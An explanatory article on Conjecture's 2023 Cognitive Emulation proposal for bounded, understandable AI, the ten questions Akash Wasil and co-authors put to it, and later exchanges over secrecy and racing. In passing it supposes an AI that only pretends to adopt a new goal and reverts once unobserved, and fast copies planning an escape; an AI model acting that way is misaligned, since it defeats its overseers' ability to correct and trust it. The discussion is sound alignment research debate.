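# Akash Wasil's 2023 questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation proposal

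## What did Conjecture propose in February 2023?

On 25 February 2023, Conjecture, an AI safety startup in London, announced Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), a plan to build artificial intelligence out of parts that people understand, so that the whole system reasons roughly as a person does. Conjecture hoped that the builders could then say in advance what the system would be unable to do. Three years later, its chief executive, Connor Leahy, said that the company was drawing to a close.

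The plan responds to the way developers build modern AI, called end-to-end training. They train one large neural network on data or rewards, and the network develops internal methods that nobody designed and that researchers can only partly understand afterwards. This has produced very capable systems, but their makers can't say exactly what a new one can do until people have tried it. Many researchers fear that this will end badly once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. AI alignment is the field that tries to make such systems reliably do what people want.

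### Conjecture before CoEm

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in March 2022 with five employees. Most of the founders and early staff had come from EleutherAI, a research collective that built large language models and released them openly. In its founding announcement, Conjecture (2022) said it was a for-profit company because a business with products on the market could raise money quickly, choose investors who supported its mission, and leave the founders in complete control. Its backers included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The company raised about $10 million in 2022, most of it from commercial investors.

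Conjecture's early research was largely on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained network. This is hard partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Conjecture's team proposed analyzing polytopes instead, which are regions in the space of a network's possible internal states, and found that they mixed unrelated things less than neurons did. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) described the practical use of the polytope work as "negligible" and reported that "most of our efforts to date have not made meaningful progress" on alignment. The company decided to stop spreading its limited money over many projects and to concentrate on one unifying agenda.

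Three months later, Conjecture published *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), subtitled "A Naive AI Safety Proposal", which introduced CoEm as the company's new primary safety proposal and research direction. The copy on the company's website has no individual byline, but the *Conjecture (org)* page, an index of the company's posts on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety work first appears, lists Leahy and Alfour as the authors. They wrote that similar ideas had come from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, from the research organisation Ought and, to a degree, from others in the field, and that Conjecture's contribution was to take the ideas seriously and put them together.

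### The five elements

Leahy and Alfour wanted an AI to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." A modern chess program can learn by playing against itself millions of times. The resulting network beats every human player, but nobody can read off its reasons for a move. A strong human player recognises a familiar pattern, considers a few candidate moves, follows each some way ahead, and can usually explain why she rejected one. A CoEm would have to play well in the way the human does. Conjecture described CoEms as a restriction on the design space, meaning that developers would build only AIs that emulate something human-like.

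"Emulation" here has its computer science meaning. An emulator lets a laptop run a game written for an old console by reproducing what the console's chips did, without copying the chips themselves. Conjecture wanted to do the same with thought through logical emulation, which reproduces what a thought process does and ignores the neurons that carry it out. Leahy and Alfour had no interest in physical emulation, which would simulate the brain itself, cell by cell. They wanted each piece of a CoEm to have the outputs and effects that a human mind would logically produce, and not to "leak", whether it ran on a neural network or hand-written code.

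A leak here is hidden activity that a component's description leaves out. Conjecture's standard was that "no unaccounted for weirdness happens in the background by default" and that any weirdness that does happen should be explicit. The model was the programming language Rust, which by default prevents a class of errors in which a program reads or overwrites memory it should not touch. A programmer who needs to do something the language cannot check must mark that code with the keyword "unsafe". Rust's guarantees lapse only inside the marked code, so later readers know where the danger is.

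In this way, Conjecture wanted to mark what it called "Magic", computation that works without anyone knowing how. This includes most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition, which nobody can yet explain either. Developers ordinarily make AI more capable by adding Magic. They put more computing power into a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs they can see but whose workings they cannot. Conjecture proposed reducing the amount of Magic instead, so that developers would understand how they had obtained each new ability. It conceded that many useful functions would realistically need some Magic, and asked developers to use it as seldom as possible and keep a clear record of where they had used it and why.

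All this bookkeeping was meant to make a system's abilities predictable. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a larger model's average error will fall as it gets more data and computing power. They do this with power laws, which are regular curves fitted to earlier models, but these curves do not show which abilities will arrive along with the lower error. Leahy and Alfour's example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. People discovered many of its abilities only long after its release, and in early 2023 they were still finding new uses for models of that kind, along with failures that nobody could explain. GPT-3's surprises did little harm, but a much stronger system that looks harmless might become dangerously capable, and its makers would have no way of telling when.

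Conjecture's alternative was a bounded system, whose builders can say in advance what it will not be able to do. Conjecture argued that if developers know how a system gets its results, they can know the limits of what it can do. Understanding the parts deeply enough should therefore let them predict and track the system's abilities, keep those abilities within a human-like range, and rule out sudden changes in its behavior. Conjecture called this "one of the core hopes" of the shift and did not present it as already achieved.

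Leahy and Alfour set the bound at the human level because people have long experience of where human thinking works tolerably well and where its failures do only limited damage. Laws and institutions depend on that experience, and on the assumption that nobody they govern has abilities far beyond the human. They also depend on other human constraints, including emotion, culture and the wish to stay alive. Conjecture argued that ordinary regulation would fail for AGI because no one can ensure that the AGI somebody builds will respect those unwritten assumptions. On its account, a CoEm would respect the limits on ability by design, and would tend to fail in ways that people recognise. Leahy and Alfour said explicitly that they were not calling humans "inherently aligned", and they did not expect human thinking to hold up especially well in extreme conditions, such as a hundred thousand years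 of a mind repeatedly improving itself.

Conjecture offered a "litmus test" for telling a real CoEm from "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI." If CoEms replaced the humans in any scheme, the scheme should still work and its behaviour should not change drastically. One might imagine CoEms replacing the clerks in an accounts department who check one another's entries. The CoEms would pass if the checks still caught about the same errors, but fail if the department began producing results that its procedures had never allowed for.

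The remaining element concerns control. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let its operators correct, redirect or stop it. In the announcement, Leahy and Alfour called humans "sorta, kinda, sometimes, corrigible-ish" and gave three examples. Speedrunners put enormous effort into reducing a fairly arbitrary number, the time they take to finish a video game. Scientists design experiments and produce new knowledge. Workers will do many kinds of task for pay. In all three examples, people take up a goal and work hard at it. This is closer to the related property of retargetability, which is how readily a system can take on a different goal or task and really pursue it. Conjecture used that word without defining it, and moved from one idea to the other within a few lines.

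Conjecture expected retargetability, the ability to take on whatever task a user sets, to come fairly naturally from building human-like cognition. It regarded emotions, values and desires as "mostly contingent", meaning that they happen to accompany human reasoning and a designer could largely leave them out. So a CoEm would keep this human ability but lack most of the desires that make human employees complicated.

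### How a CoEm differs from an uploaded brain

The name makes it easy to confuse a CoEm with an older idea. The economist Robin Hanson uses "em" for a simulation of a particular person's brain, made by scanning the brain and running the result on a computer. Most people call this an upload. Some writers on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have favoured uploads as a comparatively safe route to machine intelligence, and Leahy and Alfour took care to explain why their safety argument for CoEms is different.

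Trust in an upload depends on the process that made it. If the scan and the simulation are faithful, the upload will act as the scanned person would have acted, so anyone who trusted the person has grounds to trust the copy. But its makers can copy a mind without learning how it works, and they cannot read its reasoning from the simulated neurons. Conjecture wanted people to be able to trust a CoEm because they understood it. It was to be "in itself understandable", with its few areas of Magic documented, and for that reason Conjecture called CoEms "much cleaner" than ems. Since a CoEm is not a copy of a person whom people already trust, the argument for its safety fails if its makers do not understand it.

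### The intended payoff and the conceded limits

Conjecture's stated goal was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", and it thought the former would be far simpler to build. It offered CoEm as a step towards fully solving the alignment problem. Once developers had powerful systems that stayed within the human range and did the tasks they were given, they could use those systems to work on the remaining hard problems. Leahy and Alfour said CoEms might greatly speed up two kinds of work: epistemology, meaning the study of how to reason well about problems like alignment, and more formal alignment methods that would hold even for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They hoped this would end the period of acute danger before anyone deployed the first AGI. In the meantime, they thought, researchers could still learn a great deal about alignment from systems at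 the existing level, and should learn all they could from them before building anything stronger.

Conjecture conceded that this was a slower path to AGI. Chess illustrates what it expected to give up. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took a great deal of specialised human work. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced twenty years later, learned by playing against itself. It is in some sense the simpler system, and it is far stronger. The comparison concerns only labour and strength, because Deep Blue, which searched millions of positions a second, did not play for human reasons either. Still, a company that builds its AI from separate, understood pieces and puts human knowledge back into the design should expect to do more work than its rivals for each gain in ability.

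A CoEm would not be fully aligned either. Leahy and Alfour contrasted it with a "CEV agent", named after Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition. A CEV agent would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, so it could be left to run unsupervised, whereas a CoEm would need supervision. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in June 2023, Leahy said that an aligned system asked to shoot you in the foot would refuse and bring you flowers, while a CoEm would take off the whole leg.

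The proposal therefore offers no protection against misuse. Conjecture promised safe behaviour only for careful users, so a malicious or negligent one could still cause a disaster. In a footnote, Conjecture corrected its statement that CoEms would "limit" systems from entering dangerous regimes, saying instead that they would "allow the user to limit" them. The company described its plan as a move from a world in which things always blow up to one in which "it is possible to not blow things up".

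### Why the details stayed secret

The announcement describes some of the intuitions behind the approach but very little of the engineering. Leahy and Alfour wrote that Conjecture would not share much technical detail for now because most other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible.

This followed from a rule the company had made the summer before. An infohazard is information whose spread could do harm, and Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) narrows the term to information that would bring AGI closer by making AI systems more capable. The policy covers code that trains networks faster. It also covers the fact that Conjecture is interested in using an already published technique to train networks faster, since revealing that interest alone would draw attention to the technique. Staff classify every project as secret (open only to people on a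 written list), private (open to a loosely defined group), or public. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities starts out secret.

The policy includes a calculation to justify this caution. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. That falls to about 21 per cent if each person's chance is 95 per cent, and to about 4 per cent if it is 90 per cent. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would get out.

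CoEm was a natural candidate for such treatment, because a working method for building capable systems from understandable parts would also show others how to build capable systems. The announcement went through review under the policy before publication. It described the properties a CoEm should have, but not what its building blocks would be or what experiment might show that the approach was working. Twelve days later, Akash Wasil and two co-authors posted *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, a list of ten questions, many of them requests for the missing details.

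## What did Wasil and his co-authors ask?

In early 2023 Akash Wasil, who had been a PhD student in clinical psychology at the University of Pennsylvania, was fairly new to AI safety. He posts as Akash on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, where he describes his work as governance and strategy research and "field-building", or bringing more people into the subject. On 30 December 2022 he had published *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan*, his first written assessment of an alignment plan. OpenAI hoped to build AI assistants that would be better than people at alignment research. Wasil broke the plan into six steps that all had to succeed, judged that OpenAI had adequately discussed only one, and listed questions for the company.

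Wasil examined Conjecture's proposal in a similar way, but this took a few hours, whereas he had spent a week on OpenAI. The LessWrong header of *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* lists the accounts of Wasil (Orpheus16) and Nicholas Kees Dupuis (NicholasKees), who had given Wasil feedback on the OpenAI essay. The third author is named only in the text, as Charlotte. Each of the three re-read Conjecture's announcement and wrote down questions alone. They then discussed their questions, merged their lists, and posted the result on both forums on 9 March.

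### Requests for examples and details

In half of their ten questions, Wasil and his co-authors asked Conjecture to be concrete. They wanted to know what a CoEm's building blocks would be, and what past work had shown how to build powerful systems that people can understand. Conjecture had promised "understandable, discoverable and implementable" building blocks without naming one. The hard part is combining the power of GPT-3 with the understandability of a payroll program. The only system of hand-designed parts that Conjecture had mentioned was Deep Blue, which it had cited as the weaker machine in a comparison.

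They also asked for examples of the "knowledge of building systems that are broadly beneficial and safe" that Conjecture said people have, so long as those systems stay at human levels of ability. They were following Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-time contributor to LessWrong, who had replied to Conjecture's post that people do not know how to do this, and that their ignorance is a major reason for the current mess. Dai pointed to business leaders who race for AI to make a competitor "dance", as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had just said of Google. He added that even organisations founded for AGI safety were racing and handing the results to companies like Microsoft with little control over their use. He then quoted Conjecture's reason for secrecy, that most other developers were racing, and asked how this could be true if people also knew how to build safe and beneficial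 systems.

Igor Ivanov, commenting under the ten questions, assumed that the "systems" were institutions such as courts, governments, corporations and universities. If so, Conjecture has a partial defence. Another reader answered Dai that food and medicine, despite their faults, are much better than in Victorian times. Conjecture had also made only a modest claim about human thinking. But people with ordinary human abilities are running the race to AGI, which Conjecture feared most. If CoEms replaced the staff of a company in that race, the company would be expected to keep racing, by Conjecture's own litmus test.

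Wasil and his co-authors also asked for one example of an experiment that would belong to the CoEm agenda, building on a comment by Garrett Baker, who had asked Conjecture for a concrete research path. Baker thought the plan sounded "ok in principle" but was willing to bet that "alignment problems show up in concrete pathways." To satisfy him, Conjecture might, for example, have built a bookkeeping program from twenty small components, written down in advance which invoices it would get wrong, and then run it on ten thousand. If the program failed on the predicted invoices and no others, that would be some evidence for bounding. Unexpected successes would count against the theory as much as unexpected failures.

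Conjecture had also written that researchers could gain a great many insights "purely from mining current level systems". Wasil and his co-authors asked how it intended to do so, and whether it just meant interpretability or "digital neuroscience" (much the same work, named by analogy with studying a brain). Conjecture had spent much of 2022 on interpretability and had reported that little came of it, so if it did mean this kind of work, it needed to explain what would be different this time.

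The three authors thought that the part of the proposal about Magic "is where the juice is", but found too little explanation to evaluate it. At least two quite different research programmes would fit. Researchers could take a large trained network and explain it piece by piece until less of it was Magic, or they could avoid training a large network and compose the system from small parts. One commenter on Conjecture's post guessed that the first was the plan, and warned that the one result the commenter had studied closely gave a clear match only for single-layer linear models, which are nothing like large language models.

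It is also unclear what to count. Conjecture wanted to minimise "the amount of times" it used methods that nobody understands. A program that calls a large language model once and does everything else in readable code uses such a method only once, even if nearly all of its reasoning happens inside that call.

### Predicting what an understood system will do later

Wasil and his co-authors saw a problem with bounding even if people fully understood a system and knew what it could do now. They asked how to forecast what it would be able to do later, after deployment or in response to certain commands. They allowed that such a system might even be superintelligent, since being understandable does not by itself keep a system at the human level.

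They drew an analogy to a two-year-old. Neuroscientists who completely understood her brain could say accurately what she can do today, but not necessarily what she will be able to do at thirty. She will go on learning, and what she learns depends largely on things outside her brain, such as which language the people around her speak and whether anybody teaches her calculus. If a CoEm learns in a similar way, its builders could describe its current abilities accurately but not necessarily predict its future ones, which Conjecture needs to do.

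The starting premise favors Conjecture. GPT-3 was still surprising people after it had stopped learning, because nobody had typed in the right request before. The phrase "certain commands" covers this case, but the example of the growing child doesn't illustrate it. A better understanding of the system would presumably help, but even a full description can leave a lot to discover, just as reading the rules of chess doesn't tell anyone how to beat Kasparov.

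The likeness between the child and the CoEm is easier to attack, because developers can stop a program from learning, whereas a child will grow up regardless. A defender of CoEm could promise to freeze each system before deployment and analyse every new version from scratch. That answers the analogy as stated, but Conjecture wanted CoEms to help with unsolved research problems, and a researcher who cannot learn from last month's work is not much use. If the developers let the frozen system keep notes, some of the original problem comes back. People's brains did not change when they adopted positional number systems, but a commenter on Conjecture's post observed that they went from being bad at arithmetic to surprisingly good at it.

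Charlotte questioned what it means to lack an ability. Charlotte thinks that humans and advanced AIs are both universal Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation another computer can, given enough time and memory. Strictly, neither has unlimited memory, but a person with enough paper comes close. A clerk could in principle work through AlphaZero's calculations by hand and play its moves, but the first move would take longer than his lifetime and he would make mistakes early on. So the useful question is whether a system can do a task in a feasible time with few enough errors, rather than whether it has the ability at all.

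A small change in the error rate can greatly change how often a system completes a long task. As an illustration that does not come from the post, suppose that a task takes 100 steps, that a single wrong step ruins it, and that errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. The second system may contain no component that the first one lacks, but its lower error rate is enough to turn a task it would usually fail into one it usually completes. Forecasts of the error rate also have to be precise. If a forecaster expects 99 per cent per step and the system reaches 99.5, it will succeed about 61 per cent of the time instead of 37.

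This changes a bound from a claim that the system cannot do a task to a claim that it will fail at least a certain share of the time, which holds only while the error rate stays high. Ivanov also asked whether an AI with human-level abilities is still within the human range if it writes long texts in seconds and works around the clock. In Charlotte's view, speed is part of ability, so a human-level bound would have to specify both how fast and how well the system works.

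Charlotte then claimed that predicting how error rates fall with experience and learning seems roughly as hard for understandable AIs as for other AIs. Her case against CoEm depends on this claim, but the post gives no argument for it. A defender has a decent reply. Builders who know a system's steps can measure the error rate of each one and combine them, as in the example above. They can also work out the effect of a design change before making it. For example, they could calculate that adding a checker that catches nine in ten mistakes and makes the system redo the step would cut the effective error rate from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and raise success on the 100-step task from 37 per cent to about 90 per cent. If an end-to-end network learns to check its own work, its makers may discover the improvement only when they see its scores.

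A defender could also cap the number of steps a system takes instead of trying to forecast its error rate, because steps are easier to measure. A system that always halts after 100 steps cannot finish a task that needs 1,000, however reliable it becomes. A user could restart it where it left off, but Conjecture had promised safety only for careful users. Developers could put the same cap on a black box, but with a CoEm they would have some idea how much a single step can accomplish.

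### How easy is it to retarget a person?

Conjecture expected CoEms to be retargetable because people are, to some extent. Wasil and his co-authors doubted that people are retargetable. They took the word to mean that developers can train an AI with goal X to really adopt goal Y, rather than to pretend to follow Y and switch back to X once the developers are no longer in control.

By that standard, people are not very retargetable. The three authors agreed that someone with very advanced tools of persuasion, or with far more power, can sometimes change another person's goals, as a dictator might change a citizen's. But they wrote that even this is very hard, and that the stronger party often changes only the other's incentives or strategy. A citizen who applauds at rallies because the police are watching still has his old goals, and he will act on them when the police leave. Conjecture's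 example of the paid worker looks rather similar, because wages give someone a reason to do the accounts but rarely make her care about them. Conjecture's speedrunners presumably chose their hobby themselves, so nobody had to retarget them.

Retargeting someone's goals is even harder between equals. Wasil and his co-authors asked how you would do it to a neighbour who is as intelligent and powerful as you are. You might pay him to cut your hedge, or persuade him to support a new bus stop. Replacing what he cares about with something you have picked is harder, and he can influence you as well as you can influence him. This is awkward for Conjecture, which wanted to keep CoEms at roughly the level of the people operating them.

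However, a commenter on Conjecture's post with a background in neuroscience had argued that anyone who could edit all the connections in a human brain, wipe its memory and restore it to an earlier state would find that human quite controllable. The operators of a CoEm could do all of this, which weakens the neighbour example a good deal. It doesn't support Conjecture's explanation, though, because the control would come from the CoEm being software that its makers can read and edit, whereas Conjecture had expected retargetability to come from human-like thinking.

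Wasil and his co-authors also considered that Conjecture might have meant something much weaker, which they described as a "very weak version of corrigible alignment". This would presumably be a system that does the task it is given without any deep change of goal. If so, they wondered why the property was particularly important. Ordinary software already has it. A spreadsheet, for example, will add up any column, and it has no earlier goal to worry about. Retargetability of this kind would make a CoEm useful, but it would make it safe only if the system had no hidden goal X to go back to. Much therefore depends on Conjecture's belief that designers can leave out most values and desires, which it stated in half a sentence and did not argue for.

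### Competitiveness, staffing and cognitive architectures

Wasil and his co-authors also asked whether Conjecture believed CoEm could compete with approaches that rely on Magic. If it could not, they asked, would the plan work only with "ambitious global coordination", such as governments banning the use of Magic in training systems?

Either answer causes trouble. If CoEm cannot compete, which seems likely given that Conjecture had called it a slower path, some other company will probably reach AGI first by end-to-end training, and a safe system that arrives second will not undo the damage. Governments would have to hold the other companies back, and Wasil had little faith that they would. He had written in *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan* that governments seemed unlikely to react with useful measures in time, and that even if several major labs agreed to strict rules, a single defector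 could undermine them. He still tried to get the government to act, and had about 50 to 70 meetings on AI risk with congressional staffers in May and June 2023.

If CoEm can compete, however, it is a way of building very capable AI, and the companies that Conjecture described as racing would have good reason to copy it, perhaps without the careful parts. This half of the dilemma is an inference, because the three authors asked about competitiveness and coordination but never directly asked whether CoEm would advance capabilities. But Wasil had already raised the same worry about OpenAI's plan, which resembles Conjecture's in using AI to speed up alignment research. He feared that assistants good enough to help with alignment would also be good at making AI more capable, and that labs would have strong incentives to use them for that. Conjecture's secrecy suggests that it saw a risk here as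 well. In April 2023, *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* asked outright whether CoEm was "just another horse entering the race".

There is some middle ground between the two. A CoEm might sell well in accounting, say, where customers would pay for predictable mistakes, and still be too weak to interest the leading labs. But such a product wouldn't be enough for Conjecture, which also wanted CoEms to speed up alignment research before anyone deployed an AGI. A system that can do that can probably speed up other AI research too.

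Wasil and his co-authors asked how many technical researchers Conjecture had, and what percentage of its alignment work would go into CoEm. In the OpenAI essay, Wasil had also estimated that about 100 OpenAI researchers worked mainly on capabilities and 30 mainly on alignment, and had cited an estimate that only about 300 people worked full-time on alignment worldwide. The questions about staffing were reasonable, since Conjecture was a small company proposing a laborious method.

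Finally, they asked how far "CoEm" meant using cognitive architectures, which divide thinking among distinct parts, such as memory, planning and perception, with specified connections. If Conjecture was using them, why did it expect them to be human-like? Dividing a system into parts may make it easier to inspect, but does not make it think like a person. Deep Blue had separate parts for searching through moves, scoring positions and looking up openings, and its engineers knew what each did, but it did not play like a person. A part labelled "planner" might also be a neural network whose way of planning is very unlike a person's. Separate parts alone would not have been enough for Conjecture, because it was counting on human-like thinking to produce failures that people would recognise.

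Wasil and his co-authors accepted that answering some of their questions satisfactorily might reveal infohazards, but hoped Conjecture could address others without doing so. The building blocks and the method for reducing Magic were clearly sensitive under the company's policy. But Conjecture could have given its headcount, or explained what it meant by "retargetability", without helping anyone build an AGI.

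## How did Conjecture answer in 2023 and early 2024?

Connor Leahy replied in March 2023 under the LessWrong copy of *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*. He called the questions great and said Conjecture had been collecting others from the community and planned to answer them in a post "in the next couple of weeks". About a year later, going by the forum's rounded dates, another user, Mikhail Samin, asked whether Conjecture still planned to do so. Nobody had replied to Samin by March 2026, and searches have not found the promised post.

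Conjecture kept talking about CoEm, however, and some of what it said bears on the ten questions. It gave the two fullest accounts that summer. Leahy explained the idea to the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), released on 22 June, and the company published *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) in July.

### Building blocks and Magic

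Wasil and his co-authors had asked what a CoEm would consist of. Leahy told Greenberg that it would be a software system with neural networks among its pieces, rather than one big network. If someone who can't read code asks GPT-4 for a program, she can't tell whether the result does what she wanted or contains something malicious. A CoEm would give her the program and a causal trace, a record of the thoughts and evidence that led to each decision. She could "double-click" on any step to see what it was based on.

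GPT-4 can explain its code too, but Leahy saw no reason to trust the explanation. If you ask it why it did something, delete the answer and ask again, you may well get a completely different explanation. A CoEm's trace would have to record the process that actually produced the program.

Leahy thought this was possible because people already build computers this way. He doesn't know how all of his own computer works, but it is explained by an unbroken chain of human reasoning that runs through thousands of people at Apple, the chipmaker TSMC and the assembler Foxconn. They had to explain their work to one another, so every step must have been understandable to humans. Checking the whole chain would take an enormous amount of work, but a determined person could check any part of it.

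Greenberg objected that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain, and that their reasoning becomes checkable only when they defend the result to others. A commenter on Conjecture's February announcement, a chess player rated around 1400, had made much the same point about chess. The commenter looks only a few moves ahead and relies mostly on an "entirely opaque intuition" about which moves are good. AlphaZero seemed to play the same way. If that is how people play, a program that is good at chess for human reasons may need a lot of Magic.

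Leahy largely agreed with Greenberg. He guessed that reproducing human intuition cleanly would take about fifty years of research, and proposed using large language models to supply the intuition instead. The understandable part of a CoEm would be the process around those models. People have to compress their intuitions into words, blueprints and equations before anyone else can use them, and Leahy argued that much of human thinking happens outside the brain, in tools and institutions, where it has to be fairly simple. He said he was not certain the plan would work.

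That does answer the question about Magic, because Conjecture meant to compose systems from parts. But the plan also puts the Magic in the steps that a reader of the trace would most want explained. If a language model proposes the key idea, the trace may record only that the model proposed it. This matters little if the idea is a line of code that someone can test, but it matters more if the idea is a research direction that will take two years to try.

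The July introduction adds some engineering detail. Conjecture would train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly, and assemble libraries of "human-level AI macros", which are reusable routines for pieces of work. A larger system with a person in the loop would build a new module for any human-level task that came up. This more or less answers the question about cognitive architectures, since the design has separate parts and is supposed to be human-like because developers copy the steps people follow. However, the introduction doesn't work through a single macro or cite an earlier powerful system built this way. An outside critic had come closer to an example in April, suggesting a coordinating language model that had deliberately not been taught to code. It would have to request software in plain English, and a person or a specialised model would build each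 piece.

Neither account proposed an experiment, although that was perhaps the easiest request to meet without revealing secrets. Conjecture also did not explain how it would mine existing systems for insights, or what knowledge of safe and beneficial systems it had in mind. Leahy's example of the computer shows that large groups can build things they understand, but it does not resolve Wei Dai's earlier doubt about whether such groups can build things that are good for them.

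### How a human-level system could still be dangerous

Leahy began by telling Greenberg that CoEms would be as smart as humans "and no smarter". After Greenberg pointed out that Deep Blue and ChatGPT already exceed people in some ways, Leahy dropped the phrase. He preferred to say that a CoEm solves problems the way humans do. He expected it to outdo people in practice because it wouldn't sleep or have emotional problems. But he thought a CoEm couldn't invent a technology that the mathematician John von Neumann couldn't have invented. This limit is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly what von Neumann couldn't have invented.

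A CoEm was meant to give its user the equivalent of about a thousand human-level AGIs, rather than one AGI a thousand times smarter. Commenters on Conjecture's announcement had already objected to this idea. One wrote that running a single human-level system at human speed achieves about as much as hiring somebody, but that a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be a completely different system. They would do a million person-years of work every year. Another imagined a "civilization" of fast copies with thousands of years to plan its escape. That commenter thought the copies would probably not want to wipe out humanity if they kept roughly human values, but Conjecture hoped to leave most human values out.

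Earlier in the same interview, Leahy had said that a thousand sociopathic von Neumanns would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war. A thousand CoEms were supposed to be different because a CoEm "is not an agent". It would have no personality or wishes of its own and would work as an extension of the user's mind, with the user supplying the aims. This was also the closest Leahy came to answering the question about retargeting, since the tool he described would have no old goal to return to.

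A CoEm would stay a tool only if people used it as one. AutoGPT, a popular program at the time, ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it set its own sub-goals and acted on them. Leahy said that if you put a CoEm in such a loop and told it to build nanotechnology, "you die". In an earlier interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, he said that making a CoEm superhuman would probably be as simple as changing some variables, and that this would also be fatal.

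His answer to the forecasting question is therefore conditional. The builders can say what the system will do if the user follows the instructions, which he imagined as a 200-page safety manual. Conjecture was more confident in its July introduction, writing that developers "should always have a clear overview" of a system's capabilities and would have guarantees about its behaviour after deployment. But in the same introduction, Conjecture planned to "bootstrap" from simple workflows to harder ones. A growing library resembles the two-year-old in the ten questions, because its future abilities depend on what people add and how the additions combine. The introduction doesn't explain how to predict those abilities.

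### Leaks, secrecy and the June dispute

Other people kept asking questions, and on 11 April another post, *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation proposal*, linked back to the ten questions. The response of 24 April, which had raised the question of whether CoEm was just another entrant in the race, argued that Conjecture could speed up the race even if none of its code leaked. News that a new architecture worked might be enough to make others reproduce it, possibly without the safeguards. It added that if Conjecture kept its system private, outsiders would have to trust that it was safe, as they already do with black boxes.

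Leahy said on Clearer Thinking that if a system of this kind leaked onto the internet, somebody would remove its safety measures and everyone would die. Removing them would often make the system stronger, so people would always be tempted to do it. He wanted security at the level of a nation state and begged researchers to stop publishing. He had told the Future of Life Institute that he would use a CoEm to create enormous economic value, offer people whatever they wanted in return for not building AGI, and work closely with governments to keep the system secure. These measures might reduce the risk of theft, but they don't address the critic's other worry, because a company that guards its system so closely gives outsiders even less to check.

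In June two anonymous authors, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, posted a long attack on the company, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023). They called CoEm "incredibly ambitious" and wrote that its merits were hard to judge while Conjecture withheld the details. They suggested that if the details were infohazards, Conjecture could show them to a small group of trusted researchers. This was a sensible way around the secrecy problem, but Conjecture's published reply did not take it up.

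Conjecture's leadership called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They complained that it did not engage with the company's current direction, and recommended that the two critics ask questions about its plans and then write a summary. Wasil and his co-authors had asked ten such questions three months earlier. A few days later, the critics updated their EA Forum post to say that commenters had asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind CoEm, and that Conjecture had not yet responded.

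Conjecture had some reason to be annoyed, because the authors gave CoEm a single paragraph in a post that also questioned Leahy's character, partly on the word of people they could not name. In *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it’s reception*, they admitted skipping some very basic things, such as explaining why they were writing the series. Conjecture also renewed a standing offer to debate anyone and said it would gladly help create a questionnaire for every AI organisation to fill in about its plans.

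The reply is relevant to only one of the ten questions, the one about competition and coordination. It says that the best way to curb the race would be to push for a ban on developing superintelligence, but not whether CoEm needs such a ban to succeed. Conjecture gave no staffing figures, and the best available numbers came from hostile critics. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* counted at least 22 employees on LinkedIn, estimated that about a third of them worked on products, and reported that many interpretability researchers had left after Conjecture turned to CoEm. It could not determine how many people worked on CoEm.

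### Was there enough time, and was there a method?

One commenter on Conjecture's announcement, who had studied neuroscience for years, thought something like CoEm was the best route to a reasonably safe AGI but would take 10 to 15 years. The commenter expected mainstream machine learning to become catastrophically dangerous in about five years, and was frustrated that Conjecture had not mentioned any plan to buy time. The commenter thought that finishing in two or three years might take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and guessed that Conjecture had "a handful of smart determined people" and perhaps a few million dollars.

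Someone else answered a similar objection by citing the sequencing of the human genome. They said a rival project started nearly seven years after the first, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. Late starters do sometimes catch up, but both genome teams knew exactly what they were trying to produce, and the people working on CoEm did not.

Leahy gave a better reply in his June interview. The estimate of 10 to 15 years was based on treating CoEm as brain-like AI, which would require a great deal of work on the brain's circuits. Leahy planned to skip that work by using existing language models. This could save many years but would mean more Magic. He also told Greenberg that he was now spending much of his time with policymakers and journalists, and that slowing AI down was very important. By then, at least, Conjecture was trying to gain time, whatever its chances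 of succeeding.

One commenter wrote that if anyone knew how to make "non-magical, humanlike systems", little of the alignment problem would remain, and that the proposal "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". Another called it a list of desirable properties that was missing a "how". Conjecture's summer accounts partly supply one: they propose breaking work into human-sized steps, confining language models to a few of them, and keeping the trace. They don't show that such a system can do anything difficult. One sceptic thought CoEm resembled attempts to build AI before deep learning, and that these had hardly worked until researchers switched to Magic.

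CoEm also had defenders. One argued that nobody really knows how to do alignment, so a proposal that is "not obviously bad, and really different from other approaches" deserves credit. The same defender said that fields tend to neglect projects that will probably achieve nothing but might achieve a lot. Even the sceptic who thought CoEm harder to build than ordinary AGI conceded that many people were already working on the more obvious ideas, and that perhaps somebody should try another. These arguments make a decent case for a small company spending its own money on CoEm, but they don't justify anyone else relying on the result.

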